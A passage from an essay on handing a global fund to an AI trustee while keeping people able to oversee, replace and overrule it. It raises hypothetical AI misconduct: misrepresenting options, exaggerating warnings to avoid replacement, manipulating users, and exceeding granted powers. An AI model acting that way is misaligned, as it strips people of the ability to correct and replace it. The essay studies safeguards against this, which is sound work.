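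In the comments on Forethought's site, one reader objected that states and companies can rewrite an AI's entire character, so whoever gained control of the ruling AI would control every institution at once. The essay suggests requiring AIs from several companies to agree before they act, but the reader thought a small conspiracy could manipulate them all. Another reader posted an AI model's argument that nobody can test whether an AI has solved ethics without already knowing the answers. A commenter on the essay's sequel, also at Forethought, added that the right ways of reasoning about subjects with checkable answers may not be right for other subjects.

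A more sympathetic reader separated control over one's own life from control over society, arguing that most people already have almost no influence on their government and might live more freely under a benevolent AI. This is a serious reply to the ward objection, since one vote among 5.6 billion adults changes very little. But voters can remove a bad government together, and if people couldn't remove an AI, they would keep their private freedoms only as long as the AI allowed it.

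Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this, favoring a legal process that would let humans take back control if the handover happens early. The essay is therefore consistent with the trust model on the first stage, but differs on whether people should ever give up the power to reverse the handover. The evidence that would justify giving up that power doesn't exist yet, and waiting for it is safer as long as waiting doesn't itself cause an irreversible disaster.

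### What the trust model can answer

People can depend on experts without becoming their wards, as long as they can get a second opinion and say no. Depending on an AI trustee becomes dangerous when people also rely on it to tell them what their alternatives are. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, so a trustee able to do this would have power over people's choices even if it were always honest. This kind of dependence weakens all three of the trust model's answers to the ward objection.

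#### Beneficiaries can enforce, change or end the trust

Pettit describes several ways for citizens to control a government without running it. They can limit its powers, contest its decisions, choose who holds office and amend the rules. The example fund has a version of each, although its living beneficiaries can't use *Saunders v Vautier* to end the trust.

Under another of Pettit's tests, people who lose out from a decision should have good reason to think that it was just tough luck, and that the decision would have gone the same way without any hostility towards them. Someone whose payment fell could accept this if an independent enforcer had checked the trustee's reasons, but not if only the trustee had reassured them.

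Choosing a new trustee is harder. Suppose the AI warns before a renewal vote that replacing it would halve the fund's 5% annual return. If nobody else can estimate the effect, people would be voting without any way to check the warning. The standby system, which manages 5% of the fund, provides some independent evidence. If it had earned 4.6% a year over the past decade, voters could see that the warning was probably exaggerated. Ten years of returns would be too noisy to settle a smaller claim, such as a loss of half a percentage point.

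People also need to know in advance how to act together. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who can jointly avoid collisions because they all know the rules of the road. Drivers have no shared plan for attacking cyclists, so they have no power as a group to do it. Similarly, billions of beneficiaries can remove an AI trustee only through a procedure that existed before the dispute and that they expect each other to follow.

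#### The trust covers resources, and politics covers the rest

If the AI only invests the fund and sends out payments, as a bank does when it manages a family's money, people can still govern themselves through legislatures, courts and local associations. Limiting the AI to this role also answers much of Davis's criticism, because it leaves disputes about the public interest to politics.

The boundary would be hard to maintain if the trust held $100 trillion. At $500 per person, a country of 50 million people would receive $25 billion a year, and its government might hesitate to pass a law that the trustee opposed. The trust's terms should therefore forbid the trustee from making payments conditional on a country's policies.

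Rost identifies three ways an AI's role could grow, and each needs its own safeguard. Legislatures might give the AI more work because it did the first job well, so adding a new role should be as hard as amending the trust's terms. The AI might exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards, so the terms should define its emergency powers in advance. Its role could also grow through tasks that have no clear boundary. Buying vaccines, for example, is both an investment and a health policy, so an independent body should decide such cases.

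Even a perfect boundary wouldn't help if politicians relied on the AI trustee to design their policies. A parliament would keep its legal powers but lose much of its ability to use them if it asked the AI which taxes to raise and had no staff who could suggest a different answer.

#### People can be settlors who renew the trust

Treating people as settlors is the best of the three answers, because settlors choose a trust's purposes. A generation that sets or renews the terms decides what the fund is for, as well as receiving payments from it. This is also close to Locke's account, in which the people both create the trust and benefit from it.

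Asking people to renew the fund's terms every 30 years protects self-government only if they can imagine different terms. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns of "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their job and their vote, and argues that citizens who have lost their autonomy can't vote freely. People might approve the fund's terms only because the AI trustee had drafted, explained and recommended them.

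Personal AI advisers could help if they didn't come from the trustee's developer, but they could also manipulate their users. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) discusses this risk in reply to a critic who raised it. Several competing advisers would be safer than one, though they might share blind spots. So people should write the first draft of any new terms and keep the main choices short enough for voters to read. The trustee could then comment, as any other expert would.

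### Listing what people can still do

Readers can test any proposed arrangement by listing its important decisions and asking three questions about each. Could people make the decision using information that doesn't come from the trustee? Could they reverse it later? Could they carry it out if the trustee refused to help? The table applies these questions to the example fund.

| Decision | Make it? | Reverse it? | Carry it out? |
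|---|---|---|---|
| Send out the yearly payments | Yes, the terms set the rate | Yes, for future payments | Only if banks have their own list of recipients |
| Replace the trustee | Yes, with independent evidence | Yes, at the next appointment | Only if the standby system has passed a full rehearsal |
| Change the fund's purposes | Yes, if people can draft alternatives | Yes, at the next renewal | Yes, if a court can bind the trustee's successor |
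| Admit digital minds | Yes, after an independent hearing | Hardly, once they rely on the money | Yes, with a reliable register |
| Choose thousands of investments | Yes, but probably less well | Mostly, at some cost | Yes, by buying simple index funds |

People can govern themselves without a yes in every box. They could leave investment decisions to the AI for decades, just as they leave bridge design to engineers. A no is much more serious for decisions about who the trustee is, what the fund is for and who counts as a beneficiary. If people can't make and carry out those decisions, the ward objection is correct, however much the fund benefits them.

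It helps to go through the list twice, first without the trustee and then without any AI. People who pass only the first time don't depend on the trustee but still depend on other AI systems, which may be acceptable if those systems are independent. The second round matters most if every AI might fail or mislead people in the same way.

To keep these abilities, people would have to practise work that the AI does better, which would cost money. If the fund employed 100,000 people at $100,000 a year each to forecast, audit and draft alternatives, it would spend $10 billion a year, or $1.25 per beneficiary. These employees would also need to practise on real decisions. If they managed 1% of the fund and their annual return was one percentage point lower than the AI's, that would cost another $1.25 per beneficiary a year.

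The list should be redone every few years and include only what people have recently shown they can do. It would be a bad sign if the list kept getting shorter, if both sides in every public debate relied on the trustee's forecasts, or if the members of a renewal body couldn't describe any alternative that the trustee hadn't suggested.
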